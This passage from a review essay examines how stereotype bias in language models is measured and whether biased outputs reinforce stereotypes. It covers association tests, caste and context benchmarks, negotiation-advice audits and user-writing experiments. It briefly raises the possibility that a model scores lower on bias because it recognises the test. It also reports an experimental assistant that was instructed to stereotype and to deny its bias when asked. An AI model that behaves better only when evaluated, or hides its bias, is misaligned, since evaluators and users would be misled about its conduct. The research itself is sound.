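| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Claude presumably knows the same stereotypes whether or not it reasons first, so the score can't measure knowledge alone. The lower score with reasoning doesn't show that Claude would treat people more fairly when it reasons, because it may just have recognised the test. Apsel and Jones also tried words with no social meaning, such as "cause", which tends to appear near bad things, and "restore", which tends to appear near good ones. Reasoning did not reduce those associations in the same way, so its effect seems specific to socially sensitive topics.

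In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) fixed the answer in advance so that the result would not depend on which pairing the model chose. Their prompt tells the model to put men with careers and women with families, or the reverse, and then asks it to classify a name such as "Steve". The outcome is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the model's reasoning. Lee and Lai treat this as a counterpart to people's reaction times, which are usually longer when a pairing goes against a stereotype.

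OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more reasoning tokens on average when the instructions went against the usual association. Three of the other four models also used more in most of the ten tests. The exception, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used more for the stereotypical pairings in the tests on race and gender. About 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the pairing was counter-stereotypical, while 84% of Claude's came when it was stereotypical.

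A model may reason longer because a pairing is unfamiliar, rather than because of social bias. All five models also used more tokens when they had to put flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. The instructions dictate the answer, so token counts don't measure how far a model's outputs conform to stereotypes. Lee and Lai did not test whether the counts predict a model's decisions about people.

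### Caste across seven tasks

*Redirected, Not Removed* compares seven models on seven tasks, using about 45,000 prompts on nine kinds of bias. In its opening example, a model refuses to choose when asked whether a Brahmin (from the traditional priestly caste) or a Chamar (from a caste long treated as "untouchable") should lead a temple committee. But it fills the blank in "The ___ person was considered pure and sacred" with "Brahmin". The paper concludes that safety training suppresses stereotypes on explicit tests but leaves them in place on implicit ones.

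The table gives the stereotype scores, which leave out refusals.

| Task | Type | Range across the seven models | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two people | explicit | 0.91–1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Judge which sentence is more plausible | explicit | 0.16–0.82 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Write a longer text | semi-explicit | 0.32–0.98 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Complete a sentence | implicit | 0.57–0.99 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
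| Fill in a blank | implicit | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Choose how a text continues | implicit | 0.15–0.38 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Assign two people to roles | implicit | 0.07–0.98 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

The scores clearly depend on the task, but they don't follow the pattern in the study's conclusion. The study highlights a gap of 0.43 for GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 1.00 on an explicit task, choosing between people, and 0.57 on an implicit one, completing sentences. Averaged by type, the implicit tasks have the higher score in only three of the seven models. GPT-5.4-mini also has a gap of 0.93 between two implicit tasks, filling in blanks and assigning roles.

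The refusal in the caste example isn't typical either. On average, models refused 16% of the prompts to choose between people and made the stereotypical choice in 98% of their answers. They refused more often when a description was unflattering. In the fill-in task, they refused 8.7% of the caste prompts with negative descriptions, such as "polluted", but only 1.0% of those with positive ones, such as "pure".

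Some of the differences between tasks come from their format and wording. The study treats 0.5 as neutral throughout, but random choices would score about 0.33 on the continuation task, which has three options, and 0.25 on the caste example, which has four. The instruction in the role task is to decide "based on common societal perceptions", which is close to a request for the stereotype.

The scores change a lot between tasks, but the order of the models changes much less. In two of the tasks, choosing between people and filling in blanks, almost every score is close to 1, so these tasks can't usefully rank the models. The ten pairwise rank correlations among the other five tasks are all positive, ranging from 0.32 to 0.93 with an average of 0.61. Both versions of xAI's Grok 4.1 are among the three most stereotyped models on each of those five tasks.

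This suggests that conformity is partly a property of the model, though Lum and colleagues' results might imply otherwise. Again there are only seven models, and five come from two companies. Another problem is that GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers on three of the five tasks, including its own, and it has the lowest score of any model on all three. Its labels mostly agreed with those of human annotators, but the study doesn't report whether it judged its own answers more leniently.

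### The same question in another year

Even when the task stays the same, the setting can change the score. *Contextual StereoSet* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) added a premise to StereoSet items that specified a country, a year, a type of audience and a style of speech, such as gossip. The model then chose which of three options "most people would consider typical". Six models answered 50 items, each in 360 settings, and eight models answered 4,229 items, each in 72 settings.

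In the larger test, all eight models chose the stereotype more often when the year was 1990 than when it was 2030, by 1.5 to 8 percentage points. The other effects were less consistent. In the smaller test, presenting the item as gossip instead of a direct statement raised the rate by 3 to 7 points in five of the six models, but in the larger one it lowered the rate for some Llama and Mistral models. An audience unlike the speaker raised the rate by 13 points for DeepSeek v3.2 and 12 for Grok 4.1, but had almost no effect on Claude Haiku 4.5.

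The question is what most people would think, so a higher rate for 1990 may be accurate, since people probably did hold more traditional views then than a model would predict for 2030. Basu and Chakraborty accept that the test may measure knowledge of stereotypes. Their hiring example has the same problem. GPT-3.5 chose a candidate with a degree from Howard, a historically Black university, 20% of the time for 2024 and 2% for 1985. But the prompt was about whom most hiring managers would prefer, so the answers were predictions about employers.

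Most of these effects are also small compared with the differences between models. In the larger test, stereotype rates for items within a single sentence ranged from 36% for Mistral 7B to 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A change of a few points would rarely reorder two models that far apart, but a change of 13 points could easily reorder models with similar scores.

### Matching the test to the claim

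Psychologists faced a similar problem when they found that general attitudes predicted behaviour poorly. Their *correspondence principle* holds that a measure predicts behaviour better when the two are equally specific. Morehouse and colleagues cite a study about a case of discrimination over a worker's hair, in which people's attitudes toward Afrocentric hair predicted their responses to the case better than their general attitudes toward Black people did.

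Morehouse and colleagues apply this idea to language models by sorting tests into three levels:

| Level | Example | Suitable question |
|---|---|---|
| Associations | Pair names with words | Does the model link surgeons with men? |
| Decisions in a set task | Answer a BBQ question | Does it favour a group in this kind of choice? |
| Natural output | Write a cover letter or assess a résumé | Could it put some job applicants at a disadvantage? |

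Whether a test is realistic depends on what it is used to study. WinoBias is a poor guide to hiring, but it suits a study of how software interprets pronouns.

This scheme also implies that tests on the same level should agree more than tests on different levels. Lum and colleagues' results don't support this. Their stories, personas and exercises are all meant to be natural output, yet the correlations among them averaged only 0.09, no higher than their correlations with the short test. Because the study covered so few models, this isn't strong evidence against the expected pattern, and nobody seems to have tested for it on a large set of current models.

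Testing the intended use directly would avoid the problem, and Morehouse and colleagues agree that this is reasonable when the use is narrow. A general-purpose model has too many uses to test them all, so quick association tests can still show where to look more closely. But a teacher worried about the balance of men and women in AI-written English exercises should test those exercises, as Lum and colleagues advise. To find out whether the exercises strengthen students' stereotypes, the teacher would need to test the students too.

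## Whether the measures capture the reinforcement of stereotypes

Reinforcement is a causal effect on people. Their stereotyped beliefs, writing or choices become stronger because of a model's outputs. Bias and conformity scores describe only the outputs. Suppose a model writes English exercises in which nearly every engineer is a man, so its conformity rate is high. Anyone who concludes that the exercises reinforce students' stereotypes is relying on four premises:

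1. The score reflects agreement with a stereotype that people hold.
2. The outputs people get in ordinary use lean the same way as those in the test.
3. People take in enough of these outputs to be affected.
4. As a result, their beliefs, writing or choices become more stereotyped than they would otherwise have been.

### What a score can support

| Premise | Bias score | Conformity score | Evidence that would support it |
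|---|---|---|---|
| People hold the stereotype | no | yes, if the key records beliefs | ratings by people from the same society |
| Ordinary outputs lean the same way | only if the test uses such outputs | only if the test uses such outputs | samples of real use |
| People take in enough of them | no | no | records of what people read |
| People change as a result | no | no | an experiment with a comparison group |

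A bias score can't support even the first premise, because it doesn't show whether the outputs follow stereotypes or reverse them. A conformity score supports it better, provided its key comes from human ratings rather than labour statistics.

Neither kind of score shows what happens in ordinary use unless the test resembles that use, and because the tests agree only weakly with each other, there is little reason to assume that a result will carry over. A large number of users also does not establish how many people are exposed to stereotypes. *Contaminated Collaboration* cites a survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, in which the share of students using AI rose from 66% in 2024 to 92% in 2025. The survey counts students who use AI for any purpose, so it does not measure how many read stories about engineers.

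Four plausible premises can still make a weak argument. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only 41%.

A model can also do harm without reinforcing stereotypes. If a company lets a model choose whom to interview, stereotyped choices can keep applicants from getting a job even if nobody's beliefs change.

### Sentiment as a stand-in

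Some tests infer the reinforcement of stereotypes directly from a model's outputs. MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, is considering such a test. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents the nonprofit's benchmark of how chatbots respond to prompts about 12 hazards, such as violent crime and self-harm. Bias is not among the 12, but the paper describes an ongoing study that could lead to a bias test.

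The study uses pairs of prompts that differ only in gender. One pair, based on the stereotype that ballet is for girls, has a prompt about a girl and a prompt about a boy. Software scores how positive each response is, and the study uses the difference as a "proxy for implicit stereotype reinforcement". The pairs cover only stereotypes that earlier research has documented in the English-speaking United States, which helps with the first premise. The test could also detect a model that encourages the girl and discourages the boy. That would be evidence of unequal treatment, but nobody has measured the effect on a reader.

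Sentiment can also be equal when the stereotype is present. Suppose a parent writes that a child wants to take up ballet. For a daughter, the model replies, "How lovely! Ballet will make her graceful." For a son, it replies, "How lovely! Ballet will make him strong for football." The replies are equally warm, so the difference in sentiment is about zero, but the model associates ballet with grace for the girl and justifies it as football training for the boy.

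Conversely, if the model warns that classmates may tease the boy and suggests how he could respond, its reply will probably score as more negative, even though it supports a counter-stereotypical choice.

Real texts show a similar problem. *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024) studied stories that people wrote with predictive text. In some, writers portrayed female characters more positively than male ones but with less agency. Judged by sentiment alone, these stories would seem to favour women.

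*A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that most efforts to reduce harm from models' stereotypes have focused on how positive or negative the associations are, although positive ones can also do harm. *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (Leidinger and Rogers, 2024) used a wider set of measures: refusals, toxicity, sentiment and regard (how favourably a text portrays a group). A hostile stereotype would affect several of these, but all four might miss a positive one such as "Asians are good at math".

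Ghosh and colleagues describe their plan as a prototype for collecting feedback, so it may change. A fairly simple improvement would be to check the content of each pair of responses against a stereotype key, for example by recording which activities the model recommends to boys and to girls.

### Career plans written with a biased assistant

Testing directly whether a model reinforces stereotypes requires human participants. *Contaminated Collaboration* had 123 undergraduates each write a career plan of at least 200 words for a fictional graduate. The study used four biographies, each in a male and a female version that differed only in name and pronouns. The researchers randomly assigned 40 students to write without AI, 41 to use the neutral version of Llama 3.3 described earlier, and 42 to use the version instructed to stereotype. The students worked in a lab, where they could not use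 other AI tools. Those with an assistant had to send it at least three messages, and all the students decided on the final text themselves.

The study recorded whether the recommended job matched the stereotype for the graduate's gender. It also used a classifier to label each sentence in an essay as "agentic" (about independence, goals or achievement) or "communal" (about warmth or cooperation). The essay's agency score is its share of agentic sentences.

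| Help | Agency, male graduates | Agency, female graduates | Gap | Stereotyped job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 | 18 of 40 |
| Neutral assistant | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 | 16 of 41 |
| Biased assistant | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 | 30 of 42 |

Students with the biased assistant described women with much less agency than the other students did, but described men with about the same amount. The gap in agency between men and women in their essays was about 70% as large as in essays the assistant wrote alone (0.343), so the students passed on much of the bias.

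The congruence rate can mislead when one type of job is common among both men and women, but this doesn't explain the result for jobs. With the biased assistant, 14 of the 19 plans for men recommended a male-typed job, and 16 of the 23 plans for women recommended a female-typed one. Even if every other plan had recommended a job typed for the opposite gender, men would still have received male-typed jobs 43 percentage points more often than women. The comparison with the neutral assistant is statistically strong (*p* = 0.004). The comparison with students who had no AI is weaker (*p* = 0.024) and would not be significant after a strict correction for three comparisons.

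The bias therefore carried over into the students' writing and job recommendations. The study suggests that students can "unknowingly internalize gender stereotypes", but it didn't test what they believed about men and women afterwards. A student may leave a phrase in an assistant's draft unchanged without agreeing with it.

The evidence that the students were unaware of the bias is limited too. None of those with the biased assistant reported anything unusual about its suggestions, but each student saw advice about only one graduate, so nobody could compare the advice for a man with that for a woman. They did know that the assistant had influenced them, rating its influence on the recommended career at 3.50 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.71 in the neutral group.

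The biased assistant also had instructions that an ordinary product is very unlikely to contain, including one to deny the bias if asked. The experiment shows that people can pass on an assistant's strong bias, but not that the assistants students normally use are this biased.

The agency gap was smaller with the neutral assistant than without AI, but this is weak evidence that the assistant reduced stereotyping. Most of the reduction comes from the plans for men, which scored 0.074 lower on agency with the neutral assistant. The plans for women scored only 0.012 higher, and neither difference is significant.

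### Single-word suggestions in stories

Baumler and Daumé tested a weaker form of help. Their 414 participants each continued seven story openings on a smartphone. For 340 of them, the keyboard offered up to three possible next words from a language model. For each story, the researchers had the model either follow stereotypes or go against them, for example by suggesting words that made a doctor a man or a woman. The other 74 participants wrote without suggestions.

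The results include conformity ratios, which are the numbers of stereotypical characters for each counter-stereotypical one. The table converts these into conformity rates. For the two weddings, the stereotypical choice is a spouse of the other gender.

| Character | No suggestions | Stereotypical suggestions | Counter-stereotypical suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | 87% | 91% | 58% |
| President | 94% | 97% | 70% |
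| Doctor | 86% | 88% | 55% |
| Joe's spouse | 92% | 92% | 75% |
| Sherry's spouse | 85% | 89% | 59% |

Stereotypical suggestions made no significant difference in any of these stories. *Contaminated Collaboration* reports that biased predictive text increased stereotypical content, but the evidence is weak. The ratio for presidents more than doubled, from 14.67 to 34.33, but the conformity rate rose by only about 3 points.

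The stories people wrote without suggestions were already so stereotyped that the suggestions could add little. The group without suggestions was also small, so the result doesn't rule out a modest effect. Four of the five rates did move in the stereotypical direction.

Counter-stereotypical suggestions had a much larger effect, which was significant for every character except Joe's spouse. But even when all the suggestions went against the stereotype, stereotypical characters remained more common. Participants often overrode the suggestions. They were significantly less likely to accept a word that would make the detective a woman than one that would make the detective a man.

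A score for the model's suggestions doesn't directly show how stereotyped the finished stories will be. In 2023, 26.3% of American detectives were women. If the share of women among the stories' detectives rises linearly with the share the model suggests, a model that suggested women 26.3% of the time would lead people to make only 17.7% of their detectives women. To get 26.3% in the stories, the model would have to suggest women 52.2% of the time. A test of its outputs would then show near parity, although the stories matched the workforce.

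The unaided stories also matter for the fourth premise, because reinforcement depends on what people would otherwise have read or written. If a model's stories had a conformity rate of 80%, they would be clearly stereotyped, but less so than the stories these participants wrote without help. Readers would meet fewer stereotypical characters if the model's stories replaced the participants'. This comparison is rough, since it rests on five characters in very short stories by online workers, but a conformity score includes no comparison with what people write unaided.

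### A study that found no transfer

In *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023) studied 231 people who reviewed business plans in German. Fifty-two were students in a university class who got automated advice on their reviews, such as to shorten their sentences. The other 179 did the task online; 40 had no help, and the rest received suggested sentences from GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The researchers found no significant difference in gender bias between reviews written with a language model's suggestions and those written without them.

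The suggestions had almost no bias to transfer to participants, with bias scores between 0 and 0.0001, where 0 means no lean. The online participants reviewed a plan about ski instruction, which Wambsganss and colleagues call a neutral subject that doesn't lend itself to measuring gender bias. Inside the GPT-2 model, career words were much more strongly associated with men's names than with women's (1.57 on a scale from −2 to 2), but this association didn't appear in its suggestions. The study is therefore better evidence against inferring biased outputs from a model's internal associations than against an effect of biased outputs on people.

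The score would also miss some stereotypes. Each word's value is the logarithm of how often the word appears near male words relative to female ones, so a positive value means a lean toward men. The researchers averaged these values over each review, so if a review linked "leader" with men and "caring" with women, the two could cancel out, as opposite gaps do in the skew metric.

These differences make the three experiments easier to reconcile:

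| Study | Lean of the assistant | Form of help | Effect on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Contaminated Collaboration* | strongly stereotypical | conversation with a chatbot | clearly more stereotyped |
| Baumler and Daumé | stereotypical | single words | no significant change |
| Baumler and Daumé | counter-stereotypical | single words | usually less stereotyped, never reversed |
| Wambsganss and colleagues | none measurable | whole sentences | no significant change |

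The results of the two experiments with stereotypical assistants do conflict, perhaps largely because the assistants offered different forms of help. A chatbot can propose a career, give reasons and draft a paragraph, while a keyboard suggests one word at a time to someone who may already have a character in mind. Earlier research that Baumler and Daumé cite found that longer suggestions influenced the opinions people expressed more than shorter ones did. The experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and measures, so nobody yet knows how much the form of help matters. A study that gave the same stereotyped content to some people as single words and to others as whole paragraphs would give a better answer.

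### From changed text to changed beliefs

None of these experiments tested whether stereotyped outputs changed people's beliefs. Baumler and Daumé asked participants how different groups are viewed, but used the answers to study who accepts which suggestions. Most participants who received suggestions had seen both kinds before answering, so the answers couldn't show the effect of either.

The closest evidence comes from other subjects. Kay and colleagues altered image search results, which changed people's estimates of the share of women in a job, at least immediately afterwards. *Contaminated Collaboration* cites an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) in which biased autocomplete suggestions shifted users' attitudes on societal issues, often without their noticing. This makes an effect on stereotypes more plausible, but Baumler and Daumé point to research in which stereotypes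 were harder to change than other opinions, so the effect might be smaller.

An AI's effect on people's bias can also disappear once they stop using it. Baumler and Daumé describe an experiment by Wang and others (not the Wang and colleagues who studied invented profiles) on how much people would bid for rental homes. When a biased AI explained its suggestions, people's bids became more biased against Black hosts, but this stopped once they no longer had the suggestions. Showing that reinforcement lasts would require a second measurement, preferably weeks later and without the AI.

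### Different advice for men and women

The second premise is better supported for advice, because several tests have used questions that people might ask. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested models with 86,000 requests for advice on negotiating a job offer. Its open-ended prompts were based on how professionals had used an AI negotiation coach in executive courses.

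In the larger part of the study, only the name and pronouns indicated the candidate's gender. Four models each answered 20,000 requests, and all recommended higher salaries for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at $1,594.

The models also ranked 25 things a candidate could negotiate for. For remote work and parental leave, the odds of a higher ranking were about 2.3 times as high for women as for men. For stock options and help with relocation, they were about 1.6 times as high for men as for women. Born and colleagues had 500 American adults rate how strongly each item is associated with a caregiver or a breadwinner. The models tended to rank caregiver items higher for women and breadwinner items higher for men. The rank correlation between the adults' ratings and the extra importance the models gave an item for men was −0.71,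 with a 95% interval from −0.86 to −0.45.

The salary gap is a bias score, with the advice to the other gender as the reference. The correlation measures stereotype conformity, and its key comes from human ratings, so the study supports the first premise well. It supports the second fairly well, although the candidates were invented, and provides no evidence on the other two. Despite the word "Reinforces" in the title, Born and colleagues state that they did not study how users respond, and that any further effects depend on whether users follow the advice.

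They do have some reason for concern. They note that decades of research show that people's expectations before a negotiation affect the result, so a woman who accepts a lower target may end up with lower pay. That would be a harm even if neither she nor her employer came to hold a stronger stereotype. If the advice led her to ask for parental leave instead of stock options, her choices would have become more stereotyped, which counts as reinforcement even if her beliefs stayed the same. But if she already wanted the leave, the advice may not have changed her choice.

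Some women may value flexibility more than pay, and the models may have learned this from real preferences. Born and colleagues reply that it is still discrimination to apply a group average to someone who has said nothing about her own wishes. They add that preferences partly result from workplace norms and expected caring duties. Their reply is a good reason to object to the advice, whether or not the advice affects stereotypes.

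Earlier tests found gaps of very different sizes. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) asked models what salary junior and senior specialists in five fields should request in Denver. TNW (2025), a technology news site, reported that the gaps were largest in law and medicine, while the advice in the social sciences was nearly identical for men and women. In TNW's most striking example, the suggested salaries were $280,000 for a woman and $400,000 for a man. A single pair of answers is weak evidence of the usual gap, and the largest average gap that Born and colleagues found was about an eighth of that $120,000 difference.

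Girls and boys also get different advice from ChatGPT, according to Demokraatti's *Selvitys* (2026), a Finnish news report on a study by the children's rights organisation Plan International. The researchers tested ChatGPT 5.3 in a private browser window so that earlier conversations wouldn't affect the answers. It suggested careers such as nursing and childcare to girls, and medicine and firefighting to boys. It encouraged boys to ask for higher pay than girls. When asked about weight, it more often recommended walking and dancing to girls, and strength training and competitive sports to boys. It sometimes warned girls about eating disorders but never warned boys.

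The researchers say that the missing warnings may strengthen the false belief that eating disorders mainly affect girls. But a boy who asks about weight doesn't see the warning that a girl receives, so the answer could strengthen that belief in him only through what it leaves out. A more immediate danger is that a boy with an eating disorder doesn't get useful advice. The researchers also surveyed about a hundred young people on four continents, more than half of whom reportedly used AI for emotional support. This makes it plausible that many take in a lot of its advice, but a survey of use can't show whether their beliefs have changed.

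### Sorting stereotypes by their likely consequences

In *Does It Lead to Prejudice or Discrimination?*, Aoshima and Akiyama (2026) propose that researchers who can't test the effects of every stereotype on people could start with those most likely to do harm. Their method automatically identifies stereotypes in models' decisions, then assesses which may lead to prejudice (negative attitudes) or discrimination (harmful behaviour). They applied it to nine models and 70 questions with two possible answers, neither of them objectively correct. Some of the models' judgements could result in discrimination, and these matched concerns in earlier research and in the law. The method also found stereotypes in situations that earlier studies had not explored.

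This is more useful than treating all conforming outputs as equally serious, but discrimination and prejudice need different evidence. If an employer acts on a model's judgement about an applicant, that judgement can produce discrimination even if nobody's beliefs change. Prejudice is an attitude, so the claim that outputs lead to it depends on all four premises. Sorting the outputs can identify which effects to test first, but those effects still need to be tested.

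Harm ratings also depend on who gives them. Le Jeune and colleagues had both people and language models rate the associations they found in stories. The models rated stereotypes about age, income, education, religion, immigration status and several other attributes as less harmful than people did. The differences were small, at 0.13 to 0.31 points, but models from American, European and Chinese developers erred in similar ways, so averaging the ratings of several models would not remove the error.

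### The effects of counter-stereotypical outputs

A low conformity rate doesn't show that a model weakens stereotypes, for the same reason that a high one doesn't show that it reinforces them. Counter-stereotypical suggestions changed what people wrote, but Baumler and Daumé cite research in which counter-stereotypical examples had only a short-term effect on implicit biases. People may also resist such suggestions. Baumler and Daumé describe studies in which participants generally preferred gender-biased recommendations of college majors and careers to debiased ones.

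Raising people's estimates of women's share of an occupation can weaken a stereotype, but it can also mislead people about the workforce. If stories full of women engineers raise estimates, as Kay and colleagues' image results did, they could correct someone who thinks that only 5% of American engineers are women, but mislead someone who already knows that the share is about 19%. To find out which is more common, researchers would have to ask people for their estimates before and after reading the stories and compare both with the real figure.

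Counter-stereotypical characters can still conform in other ways. Baumler and Daumé's participants viewed women as warmer or more trustworthy than men, so a reliable woman detective fits a stereotype about character even though she goes against the one about the job. Mickel and colleagues raise a similar concern about stories of inspiring women. A key that covers only occupations would count all these women as counter-stereotypical.

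New stereotypes, such as that women dominate certain jobs, are harder to detect because old ratings don't reflect them. If people came to think of engineers as typically women, ratings from 2003 would still count women engineers as counter-stereotypical, so researchers would need to collect new ratings regularly. Neither the story studies nor the writing experiments tested whether a model's stories create new stereotypes, a claim that needs the same evidence as the claim that they reinforce old ones.

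Career advice that reversed gender stereotypes would not solve the problem Born and colleagues describe. A model that told every woman to ask for stock options and every man to ask for parental leave would have a low conformity rate, but it would still be using gender to guess what people want when it could ask them.
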